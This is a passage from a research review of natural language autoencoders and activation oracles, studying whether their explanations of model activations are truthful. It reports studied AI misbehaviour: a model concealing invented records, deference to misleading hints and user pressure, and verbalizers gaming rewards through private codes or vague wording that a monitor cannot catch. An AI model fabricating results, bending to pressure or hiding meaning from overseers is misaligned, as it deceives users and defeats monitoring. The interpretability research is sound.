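Differences in the models and warm starts may help explain the different findings. The flat rate comes from Claude models, and the rising rates come from open models with at most 12 billion parameters. A verbalizer built from a more capable model may be better at keeping its claims accurate while it learns to help the reconstructor. For the warm start, Anthropic used descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, while Lek and colleagues used descriptions by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such choices could affect the bad-claim rate as much as training does. For Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic's released NLA had a bad-claim rate of 92.6%, compared with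 83.7% for the version Lek and colleagues trained, although both reconstructed activations about equally well.

The rise may also occur because explanations become more specific. Suppose an explainer gets 64% of themes and 24% of details right throughout training. If half its claims are details, 44% of its claims are right. If training raises the share of details to three-quarters, only 34% are right, even though the explainer is no worse at either kind of claim. Sorting claims by specificity at each stage of training would show whether this explains the rise.

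Most false claims seem to predate reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner's NLA scored only 21% before it began. In Lek and colleagues' NLAs, the share of bad claims rose by at most 11 points during reinforcement learning, so most claims were already bad at the start. The warm start may be partly responsible. The model that writes the warm-start descriptions can see the whole text, and it includes dates and quotations. The verbalizer learns to write in the same style from one activation. When the activation doesn't contain such details, the verbalizer can imitate the style only by guessing.

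### Information that reconstruction can't reward

Lek and colleagues also point out a gap in the training objective. Ordinary NLA training teaches the reconstructor to produce one best guess at the activation. Some correct information does not improve that guess, so the verbalizer gets no reward for including it.

In their example, an activation has two entries and four equally likely values: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the explanation is "horizontal", which is true and rules out half of the possibilities. The reconstructor must still make one guess of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 when the activation is right and 4 when it is left, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the possible errors for the same guess are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess does better in either case, so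 the explanation doesn't reduce the average error.

The general rule is that the best achievable average error depends only on the mean μ of the activations that fit the explanation:

lowest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The explanation "left or right" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to (0, 0), the same as all four directions together. "Right or up" would also rule out two directions, but its mean would be (0.5, 0.5), with a length of about 0.71, and the error would fall to about 0.59. So ordinary training rewards "right or up" but not "left or right", although they are equally informative.

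The solution is to give the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the explanation. Lek and colleagues multiply the activation by a number a and add random noise of size b. In their example, b is 0.6 times a, and the blurred copy is at a(0.55, 0.50), which is nearly as close to up as to right. Without an explanation, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.48, 0.41), a compromise between up and right, and the squared error is about 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, and left is too far away to be likely. The estimate therefore moves to about (0.91, 0) and the error falls to less than 0.01, so "horizontal" now earns a reward.

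This shows that ordinary reconstruction ignores some true information, but it doesn't explain why explanations contain so many false claims. The new objective still does not check claims against the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reward unsupported wording. They therefore had to test whether it would lead to fewer false claims.

### Flow-NLA

The resulting method, Flow-NLA, keeps the verbalizer's warm start and reinforcement learning but replaces the reconstructor's task. The new reconstructor receives the explanation z and a noisy activation, and predicts the noise ε. The verbalizer's reward adds up the prediction errors over many noise levels:

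R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise and λ = log(a²/b²), which runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost no noise). The middle of the range matters most, because with very little noise the reconstructor can recover the activation without the explanation, and with almost all noise the task is just the ordinary one of making a single best guess. In the four-direction example, the correct explanation increases the reward by about log 2, which is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely pairs the activation belongs to.

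For the same three models, the two methods compare as follows:

| Target model | Training | Classification accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation those claims take up | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
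| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced bad claims by 8 to 17 percentage points with almost no change in classification accuracy. A task closer to auditing was to predict from the explanation whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. On this task, Flow-NLA scored 2 points lower than ordinary training on Qwen and 4 points lower on Apertus, but 2 points higher on Gemma.

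Flow-NLA mostly keeps explanations from getting worse than they were at the warm start. Late in training, its share of bad claims was close to or below the starting level, and writing defects had risen by only 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation. Most claims still failed the check on all three models. The new reward may not fully explain the limited deterioration, because Flow-NLA, unlike the ordinary recipe, also scores explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors. Lek and colleagues say that differences in how they ran the models limit what they can attribute to the objective.

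### Rewarding accurate claims

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8. The judge saw the source text, four continuations of it and a group of explanations. It gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and training added this to the usual reward:

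bonus = β(s − 5)/4

A score of 5 therefore leaves the reward unchanged, while a score of 9 adds β and a score of 1 subtracts it. The researchers chose β so that the bonus accounted for about half of the variation in reward. This short phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate.

They had first tried penalizing false claims throughout training, which also reduced them, but mainly by making the explanations vague. For the notice about a Korean-language event, the ordinary NLA had named the wrong university. The NLA supervised throughout training described an academic event "likely" in a "university setting", which is not false but is less informative.

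The vagueness is a reasonable response to the reward. If an explainer's guesses at details are right 24% of the time, and a right guess earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 1, guessing earns 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52 points on average, whereas leaving the detail out earns 0. The judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit, but this apparently didn't make guessing worthwhile. The brief version avoided most of the problem, raising a vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

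The short phase of supervision made the NLA more accurate about the text but less sensitive to information in the activation that the text did not contain. In a separate test, Bazzani and Mossing added a vector for a concept to Qwen3-8B's activations while it processed unrelated web pages, and the NLA mentioned the concept less often after supervision than before. A sign that the target model is making something up could be this kind of information.

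The judge's instructions did not guard against this. The judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The scoring therefore did not encourage the verbalizer to make those claims more accurate, and it somewhat favored replacing them with checkable ones.

### Recovering the text before answering questions

Oracles have a similar problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an unrelated reason about memorable brand names. They find such inventions harder to recognize than an NLA's, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question.

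In AVPO, the method Zhao and colleagues use, an explainer reconstructs the source text without seeing the question, and a separate model then answers from the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the reconstruction lacked the fact or the second model misread it. During training, the explainer generates eight reconstructions of each text and learns to prefer those that score higher. The score is weighted 0.35 for questions about the gist, 0.35 for questions about details and 0.30 for matching the names and numbers in the source.

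Zhao and colleagues tested explainers on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each of which gave the patient's name. Three explainers trained to answer questions directly gave an invented name in 87% to 99% of cases and the right name in 1% to 9%. AVPO was no better at reading names, with 3% right, but it invented a name in only 10% of cases.

The preference training does not explain this difference, since the invention rate was already 6% before that stage. Separating the two steps seems to matter more. A question-answering model can decline to answer when a reconstruction contains no name. In the study's main test, the explainers trained on questions answered at least 99.9% of the time, compared with 93% for AVPO.

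Preference training improved recovery of the gist but made other results worse. On the patient summaries, accuracy for the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any text. In the main test, the share of highly repetitive reconstructions rose from less than 1% to 28%. In another experiment, rewarding only the gist raised the gist score from 0.25 to 0.36 but lowered the score for matching names and numbers from 0.23 to 0.20.

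Even a perfect AVPO explainer would only recover the source text, so it would not reveal whether the target model had noticed a mistake.

### Claims that the text can't settle

A claim that fails the check may still be true of the activation, as with a rhyme that a model has planned but not yet written. In Bazzani and Mossing's test, for example, the researchers knew that the added concept was in the activation and not in the text. A judge with only the text would mark a correct report of that concept as unsupported. The share of false claims about the activation could therefore be lower than the published rates for the text.

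Claims about the model's thinking may also be less accurate than claims about the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an evaluation that found at least one contradicted claim in nearly every NLA explanation and concluded that readers should put little trust in the claims they can't check. This is a sensible default, because the same verbalizer writes both kinds of claim and its training rewards neither for being true. But it assumes that errors in one kind of claim predict errors in the other. The published rates don't show whether a statement that the model is unsure is as reliable as a claim about the text's theme or as unreliable as a quotation from it.

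The difficulty is greatest for the statements an investigator most wants to find. Suppose Qwen3-8B invents a record and presents it as genuine, and the NLA's explanation includes "mock license records". A judge comparing the explanation with the transcript could count this as a false claim, even if the model does represent the record as invented.

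## What accurate reconstruction proves about an explanation

The source text can't be used to check an explanation's claims about a model's internal state, whereas an NLA's reconstruction score applies to the whole explanation. But Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't prove those claims, because a description can contain enough to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. By their argument, an explanation containing "mock license records" could produce a rebuilt activation very close to the original even if the model didn't represent the records as fake.

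### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In their example of a state linked to "sorry" and "unfortunately", suppose mentioning those words is enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Deleting the true claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news then wouldn't change the explanation's score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class wouldn't either, as long as the new words didn't change the rebuilt activation. Changing the state and observing the output could separate these accounts, because they imply different behavior by the model.

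In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev generated descriptions of 1,000 activations, rebuilt an activation from each description and looked for the nearest original. The nearest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev takes this mostly as confirmation that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. A serial number would be enough if the describing and rebuilding halves of the system had both learned the numbering, but a reader would learn nothing about the activation from it.

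*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a more general version of the point. Let π be any reversible rewriting of texts, such as swapping "genuine" and "invented" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbalizer applies π to each explanation z, and the reconstructor undoes it before rebuilding the activation:

AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

The rebuilt activation is unchanged, so the FVE and every other reconstruction score stay the same. But someone reading the rewritten explanations as ordinary English would now mistake invented records for genuine ones and genuine ones for invented, and even a perfect score can't rule this out.

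### When descriptive words affect the score

The proof shows that the swapped convention is possible but doesn't show how likely it is. Both halves of an NLA start as language models that use English words in the ordinary way, and the warm start and KL penalty discourage the verbalizer from drifting away from that usage. Both halves would have to change the meanings of the same words together to reach the swapped convention, so in practice a good score is some evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean.

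Šekrst and Geld also overstate the problem when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to how an explanation characterizes a state. Suppose a model is in one state when it reads someone else's apology and in another when it is about to break bad news gently. The word "unfortunately" may trigger both. The reconstructor can rebuild the right state only if the explanation distinguishes them, and a natural way to distinguish them is to mention what the model is about to do. A state's role is sometimes also the easiest way to identify it. For example, it is hard to identify a plan to end a line with "rabbit" without mentioning the plan.

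Šekrst and Geld consider a version of this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one explanation and "rewarded" to "penalized" in others. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions and steered the model with the difference, and its output often changed to match the edit. Descriptive words can therefore affect both the reconstruction and the model's resulting behavior. Šekrst and Geld reply that each new word simply selects a different region of activation space. A false description that led to the same region would have scored just as well. Steering, rather than the reconstruction score, provided the evidence that the state mattered.

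They also doubt that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" revealed a belief. The steering vector may have worked like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. A model could respond to such a prompt whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of its instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs.

This reply is right about the score, but on its own terms, characterizing words can earn reward. How often the words that earn reward are true is still an empirical question. Deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, all the deleted claims were about the text.

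In a more relevant test, Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems with only a number, so any working had to happen internally. A judge checked whether the explanation of the last token before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. As in the historical-period test, scores rose over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then fell while reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because such information barely helps reconstruction. The judge could assess only whether a technique was plausible, not whether the model had used it.

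Šekrst and Geld propose a way to check individual claims. A researcher edits the claim about a state's role and rebuilds the activation. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. The rebuilding step takes little enough compute to apply to thousands of claims.

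### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested whether an NLA needs true statements to reconstruct activations well. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start. In one version, they told Claude to identify the features a model would use and then write something false but related. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

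At first, a reconstructor trained on the false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.33 when given Claude's descriptions, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary descriptions. By the end of reinforcement learning, the complete NLAs had nearly equal FVEs, at 0.68 and 0.70 respectively.

The explanations were still almost entirely wrong about the text. The claim accuracy of the NLA with the false start rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Zhang and Turner call the remaining 99.3% of claims implausible rather than false, because a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably be right about the computation. The ordinary NLA finished at 7.6%, which is about ten times as high but still low.

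This is good evidence that an NLA can reach a high FVE with very few true claims, but it doesn't show that the reconstructor needs no true information. Claude was told to make every statement false, yet it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. For the arpilleras text, it correctly gave the last word as "wheat". *Some observations about NLA explanations* found that removing the last of an explanation's three paragraphs, which discusses the final token, made reconstruction much worse, while removing the other two had little effect. A few correct words at the end may therefore account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy.

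Zhang and Turner also suggest that the false claims may be informative because they are false in a consistent way. If Claude makes up different things about recipes than about court cases, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the kind of false claim.

Other warm starts gave similar scores, including one that kept only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions. In a quick follow-up reported in the study's discussion, the researchers trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. After reinforcement learning, it mostly wrote invented passages, often on roughly the right subject.

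| Text used for the warm start | Final FVE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 |
| False descriptions | 0.68 |
| Last paragraph of ordinary descriptions | 0.67 |
| Last 64 tokens of the source text | 0.67 |

In the follow-up, a reconstructor given the real last 64 tokens scored 0.81. An accurate quotation would therefore have scored higher than any of these explanations, even though a reader would learn nothing from it about what the model did with the text.

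Zhang and Turner caution that their results may not carry over to the best NLAs, because they used one small, fairly old model and a small training set. They note that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more true claims than theirs even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. FVEs for different models aren't strictly comparable, but here too the score is a poor guide to whether the claims are true.

Training did remove some irrelevant content. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions fell to 9% of explanations after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. Explanations could be at most 150 tokens long, so irrelevant words left less room for words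 that helped reconstruct the activations.

If the verbalizer wrote "the model is deciding to soften bad news" about every activation, the claim wouldn't help the reconstructor, and training would probably remove it even if the rest of the description was useful. A false claim about a state's purpose is more likely to survive if it varies with the activation, because the reconstructor can then use it to help recover the activation.

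### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction. The measure starts with a score for the whole explanation:

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. The floor is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to, so a score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then changes one claim c in the explanation z and leaves the rest alone. The drop in the score is:

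Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z with c flipped)

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold. In an invented example, changing "Chicago" to "Boston" lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.83. This drop of 0.01 is below even the lowest threshold, 0.02, so the claim is not grounded.

Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose explanations had an average score of 0.84. Only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The method requires precise edits. When Dingeto tried another language model as the editor, it often rewrote surrounding text too, which made the grounded share look about seven times as large.

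These figures measure influence on the reconstruction, not whether the explanation is true. Dingeto also calls the roughly 2% figure a lower bound, because the reconstruction responds weakly even to information in the activation. In a related check, when a topic was present in the activation, the method recovered it only 28% of the time.

Flipping a claim also leaves much of its information in place, since one Korean king's name points to Korean history as well as another's. Other edits to the same NLA's explanations fit this account:

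| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The reconstruction score depends heavily on the explanation's content words as a group, but few specific claims affect it individually. Dingeto concludes that the score mainly reflects the gist of the text, and that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation. Probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as gist. An investigator checking a suspicious date or citation therefore can't rely on a high reconstruction score as evidence that the explanation's details are right.

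Dingeto tried two training methods that rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the reward, but neither increased the share of grounded claims in a separate audit. The verbalizer had mostly learned to restructure its sentences.

### Private codes between the two halves

With real text, it is hard to know which facts an activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small language models on stories written from a template. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation before the activity appeared, so it could not contain what the character went on to do.

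One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94, although it put Mia at a market with a mirror and had her go on to paint:

| Claim | True? | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Paint | No | 0.14 |

The reconstruction depended on the false words and barely on the true name. Dingeto calls such wording a private code when only the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer can use it. A code can arise because the verbalizer and reconstructor adapt to each other. If the verbalizer writes "mirror" for a group of activations, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild them from that word, and training then rewards the verbalizer for continuing to write it. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

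Dingeto tested for codes by giving the same explanations to a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. For the kinds of claim that carried codes, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* made a similar swap with two released NLAs, using the reconstructors to help rank true and false accounts of a conversation by comparing them with an explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another NLA family did at least as well as the original, so this test found no private code. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on accounts that had not been reworded, which suggests that that NLA's two halves share some private conventions. Such conventions don't explain why explanations help so little in choosing between similar accounts,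 since both models' explanations had that problem.

### Why paraphrase tests found little hidden coding

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their Claude NLAs and found little evidence of them. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the bullet points or translated the text into French, then measured the FVE again. These changes lowered it only slightly, and the drops did not grow over training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those edits also removed information that any reader could use.

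The tests detect codes that depend on exact wording well, such as an odd choice of synonym or the order of the paragraphs. They can miss a code that depends on a false meaning. If "mirror" stands for a compass, the French version will contain "miroir", and a reconstructor that can process French may rebuild the same activation. A careful paraphrase also preserves false claims, so an NLA can pass these tests even if its reconstructions depend on them.

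Dingeto found that the released Qwen NLA kept most of its score after paraphrasing, which is consistent with Anthropic's results. The private codes appeared in a much simpler setting, where small models read template stories with at most 20 options for each detail. Claude's NLAs write free prose under a KL penalty, so they may have fewer codes or none. The story experiments show that ordinary training can produce private codes, but they don't show how common such codes are in larger systems.

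Giving the Claude explanations to an independently trained reconstructor would be a more direct test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs would probably develop hidden codes if trained hard enough, although they haven't observed this in the runs they report.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model instead of the explainer. It adds simple linear classifiers, called heads, while the target model trains. Each head reads an activation and predicts something the researchers already know, such as the object in a story. Training minimizes the combined loss

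L = L_LM + w · L_heads

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is the heads' prediction loss and w sets how much the heads count. This encourages the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto then tests the model with new probes and new NLAs, because the heads could have adapted to the model in ways that don't help anyone else.

In the story models, RECAP worked almost perfectly. New probes read the chosen facts with 100% accuracy, new NLAs stated them correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared. Next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 0.1% on average.

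Dingeto also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. The chosen facts included which of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The loss rose by about 0.010 nats, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Test on Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe's AUROC for detecting the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
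| Words the verbalizer stated that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the verbalizer stated | 7% | 29% |
| Probe's AUROC for separating the verbalizer's true and false claims | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The verbalizer improved a lot, but more than half of the words it wrote were still wrong, and some reconstructions still depended on false wording. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap between what a probe could read and what the verbalizer wrote. Dingeto therefore recommends checking the verbalizer's claims with a probe.

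The reconstruction score is a poor substitute for that check. Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with false ones, choosing each replacement to keep the score as high as possible. These replacements avoided about 87% of the drop in score that random false words would have caused. A probe on the RECAP model still separated the false words from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model was close to chance at 0.51.

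RECAP helps only with content chosen in advance. For words outside the training list, probes did no better than on the ordinary model. Most of the benefit was also gone after 250 steps of further training without the heads, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Even when a fact is readable, the model may not be using it, and altering the activations barely changed Pythia's behavior.

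Researchers would need many labeled examples to apply RECAP to fabrications, because they would have to train heads to predict whether a model's own statements are true or false. Dingeto's heads predicted facts about the text, so these experiments don't show whether the method would make a model's errors readable.

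## Experiments with planted fabrications and misleading hints

Researchers can directly test whether explanations track errors by setting up cases where they know that a model went wrong and why. They can give it a task it can't complete, so that any result it reports is invented, or plant a misleading hint and check whether removing the hint changes the answer. They then check whether explanations of the model's activations show signs of the invention or the hint's effect.

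### Invented records

The phrase "mock license records" comes from Bazzani and Mossing's clerical tasks, which a broken tool made impossible to complete. They wrote 62 of these tasks, sampled 24 responses, and kept only the cases where Qwen3-8B reliably made up the missing value without admitting it.

For each case, the researchers averaged the activations in a window near the end of the invented value and generated 48 NLA explanations of the average. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for whether it indicated that the information was fabricated, and a score of at least 7 counted as a detection. In transcripts without fabrications, about 1% of explanations scored that high. If these false alarms were independent, someone reading 48 explanations from a transcript without fabrications would have a 38% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁸). The share of explanations that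 indicate fabrication is therefore better evidence than a single explanation that does.

Bazzani and Mossing plot the detection rates but don't give exact values, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. Explanations were about equally likely to mention the invention whichever activation in the invented passage they described. Averaging over more tokens raised the detection rate until the window was wider than the passage, and then the rate fell.

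Suppose, for example, that a made-up license number is eight tokens long. The activation at each token contains a signal that the number is made up, with strength 1, and unrelated content with strength 3 that varies randomly from token to token. Averaging over n tokens shrinks the unrelated content to 3/√n.

| Window | Sign of invention | Unrelated content | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
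| 8 tokens | 1 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 32 tokens | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The best window is as wide as the fabrication, which an investigator won't know in advance.

Detection rates also varied a lot between NLAs that differed only in their random seed. The variation was so large that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare NLA designs. An investigator will usually have only one NLA for a given model and won't know whether it is one of the better ones.

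The test covers concealed invention. The conversation shows Qwen that a tool is broken, so the model has the information it needs to represent its result as made up, and the judge looks for phrases suggesting that it does. The test doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as misremembering a date, where the model has no such information.

The evidence has gaps even for concealed invention. A language model reading the transcript could probably also spot the fabrication, because the broken tool is visible there. The researchers don't report this comparison. The word "mock" might also mean that Qwen represented the whole scenario as artificial, not just the record. The low false-alarm rate counts against this if the honest transcripts came from equally artificial scenarios, but the researchers don't say where those transcripts came from.

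### Honest factual errors

No published study appears to have systematically compared explanations of right and wrong factual answers. The closest is a single example from Karvonen and colleagues, who developed activation oracles. They asked Qwen3-8B for details about the film *Her* and found three errors among the 14 details in its answer. They then gave activations from individual tokens of the answer to an oracle and asked whether it was confident that the statement was accurate.

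The oracle flagged three of the 14 details, and two of those three were errors. Picking three details at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well, so the researchers didn't take the idea further.

A larger test should be feasible because Obeso and colleagues have labeled the names, dates and citations in answers by Llama-3.3-70B as supported or not, and Anthropic has released an NLA for that model. Researchers could run the NLA on those tokens and compare its explanations with probes on the same errors.

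### Wrong answers to mathematics problems

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, compared explanations of right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. They gave three open models about 900 school competition problems and told the models to answer immediately, without writing out their working. The NLA explained the activation at the last token before the answer. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation, and the researchers used the median grade.

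The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was nearly useless on this task. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly, with these results:

| What the explanation contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, perhaps among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly favored | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
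| A hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The explanations clearly differ between right and wrong answers. If an investigator treated the lack of any relevant reasoning in an explanation as a warning, they would flag 86% of Gemma's wrong answers and 24% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of (0.86 + 0.76)/2 = 0.81. For Llama, the AUROC is about 0.70.

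This isn't yet good evidence of tracking, because the researchers didn't match the right and wrong answers for difficulty. Many of the problems Gemma got wrong were much harder, and the model may not have attempted any reasoning that an explanation could report. It is also easier to make up plausible working for a right answer than for a wrong one, so the same gap could appear if the NLA were guessing the working from the problem and the answer. The graders also knew which answers were wrong. When Hu and Greenblatt presented the wrong answers to them as correct, the graders were slightly more willing to accept that an explanation pointed to the correct answer.

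Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers in the full set, only two had explanations that indicated a specific mistake with reasonable confidence. In one, the problem asked for the smallest positive n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The explanation mentioned "Carmichael properties", and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes.

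The explanation accounts for an otherwise strange answer, but Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and Gemma's answer alone. When Hu and Greenblatt edited the mistake out of the explanation and steered Gemma with the resulting change in the rebuilt activation, Gemma answered 6. But across 65 promising problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with another problem's edit corrected 10. Almost any disturbance of the activation seems to correct some answers, so the success with 561 is little evidence that the explanation had found the cause.

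In another control, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation explanations after reading only the problem. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten imitations as from the real explanation, although it usually did worse with a single imitation. The reconstruction score therefore can't rule out that the NLA recovers the problem and makes up the reasoning.

An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B showed the danger more clearly. When given activations from the text of the problem, it reliably wrote neat solutions that ended in the right answer, seemingly just as often when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong. An investigator reading one of these solutions would conclude that the model had reasoned correctly. Oracles have done poorly on arithmetic without the text to work from. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle asked to predict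 a model's answer gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.

Explanations have done better at revealing hidden steps when the model is right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a benchmark with prompts such as "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", where the hidden step is "iron" and the answer is "Fe". NLA explanations revealed much of this hidden content. But the benchmark includes only questions the model answers correctly more than 80% of the time, so it doesn't test what an explanation contains when the model retrieves the wrong element.

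### Wrong answers caused by a hint

A model may repeat a user's false claim because it makes the same mistake, or because it defers to the user on a claim it would otherwise reject. The answer is the same either way, so an investigator would want an explanation of the model's activations to show the cause.

Bazzani and Mossing tested this with 31 multiple-choice questions in a row from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option. In the last, it marked a wrong one. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer the last question five times with the square and five times without it, and required at least four consistent answers each time. They sorted the wrong answers into two groups:

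- The hint caused the error if Qwen chose the marked option with the square there and the correct option without it.
- The hint did not cause the error if Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way.

For example, suppose the square marks Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model that answers "Sydney" with the square but "Canberra" without it was misled by the square, while one that answers "Sydney" both times was already wrong.

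The final set had 438 errors of each kind, matched for question difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 read the explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated the probability that the hint had caused the error. It also saw 48 other explanations labeled with the correct cause, so that it could learn which phrases went with each.

The matching makes this a stricter test than the comparison of right and wrong mathematics answers. Every answer here is wrong, so an explanation can't help just by suggesting that a question was hard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set of marked questions, but they checked whether the explanation correctly reported which answers the mark pointed to, right or wrong, and a reader could learn that from the questions alone.

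The AUROC improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then stayed flat until training ended at round 500. It also didn't improve with input from more layers, a summary of the preceding text, or a final phase of training against false claims, although these changes helped on most other tests.

The choice of token may partly explain this result. If some options come after the square, the model can't have compared them all by that point. Explanations of the activations at the last token before the answer might work better.

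### Pressure that changes an answer

Sood (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, did use the last token of the prompt. The audit covered the two smaller NLAs that Anthropic had released, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood asked each model survey questions with and without some form of pressure toward one option:

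- a short biography of the user, ending with the option the user would choose
- a claim that most people in a survey had chosen the option
- four earlier questions whose answers all had the same letter

A model counted as swayed if it switched to the option it was pressured to choose. Sood used only opinion questions because a model that changes its answer to a factual question might be correcting a mistake.

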